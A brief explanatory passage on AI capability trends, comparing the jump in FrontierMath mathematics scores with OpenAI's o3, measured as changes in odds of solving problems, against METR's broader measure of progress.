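FrontierMath, a mathematics test, shows some signs of sudden progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 2 percent to 24 percent with OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model. That was a 15-fold gain in the odds of solving a problem, from one model. The odds rose only about twofold over the rest of 2025, then another 23-fold over the next nine months, across several models. Progress on this test was therefore much less even than the yearly figures suggest. But the reasoning methods behind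 the first jump left METR's broader measure only about two months ahead of schedule, so even a large gain in mathematics did not carry over to everything else at once.
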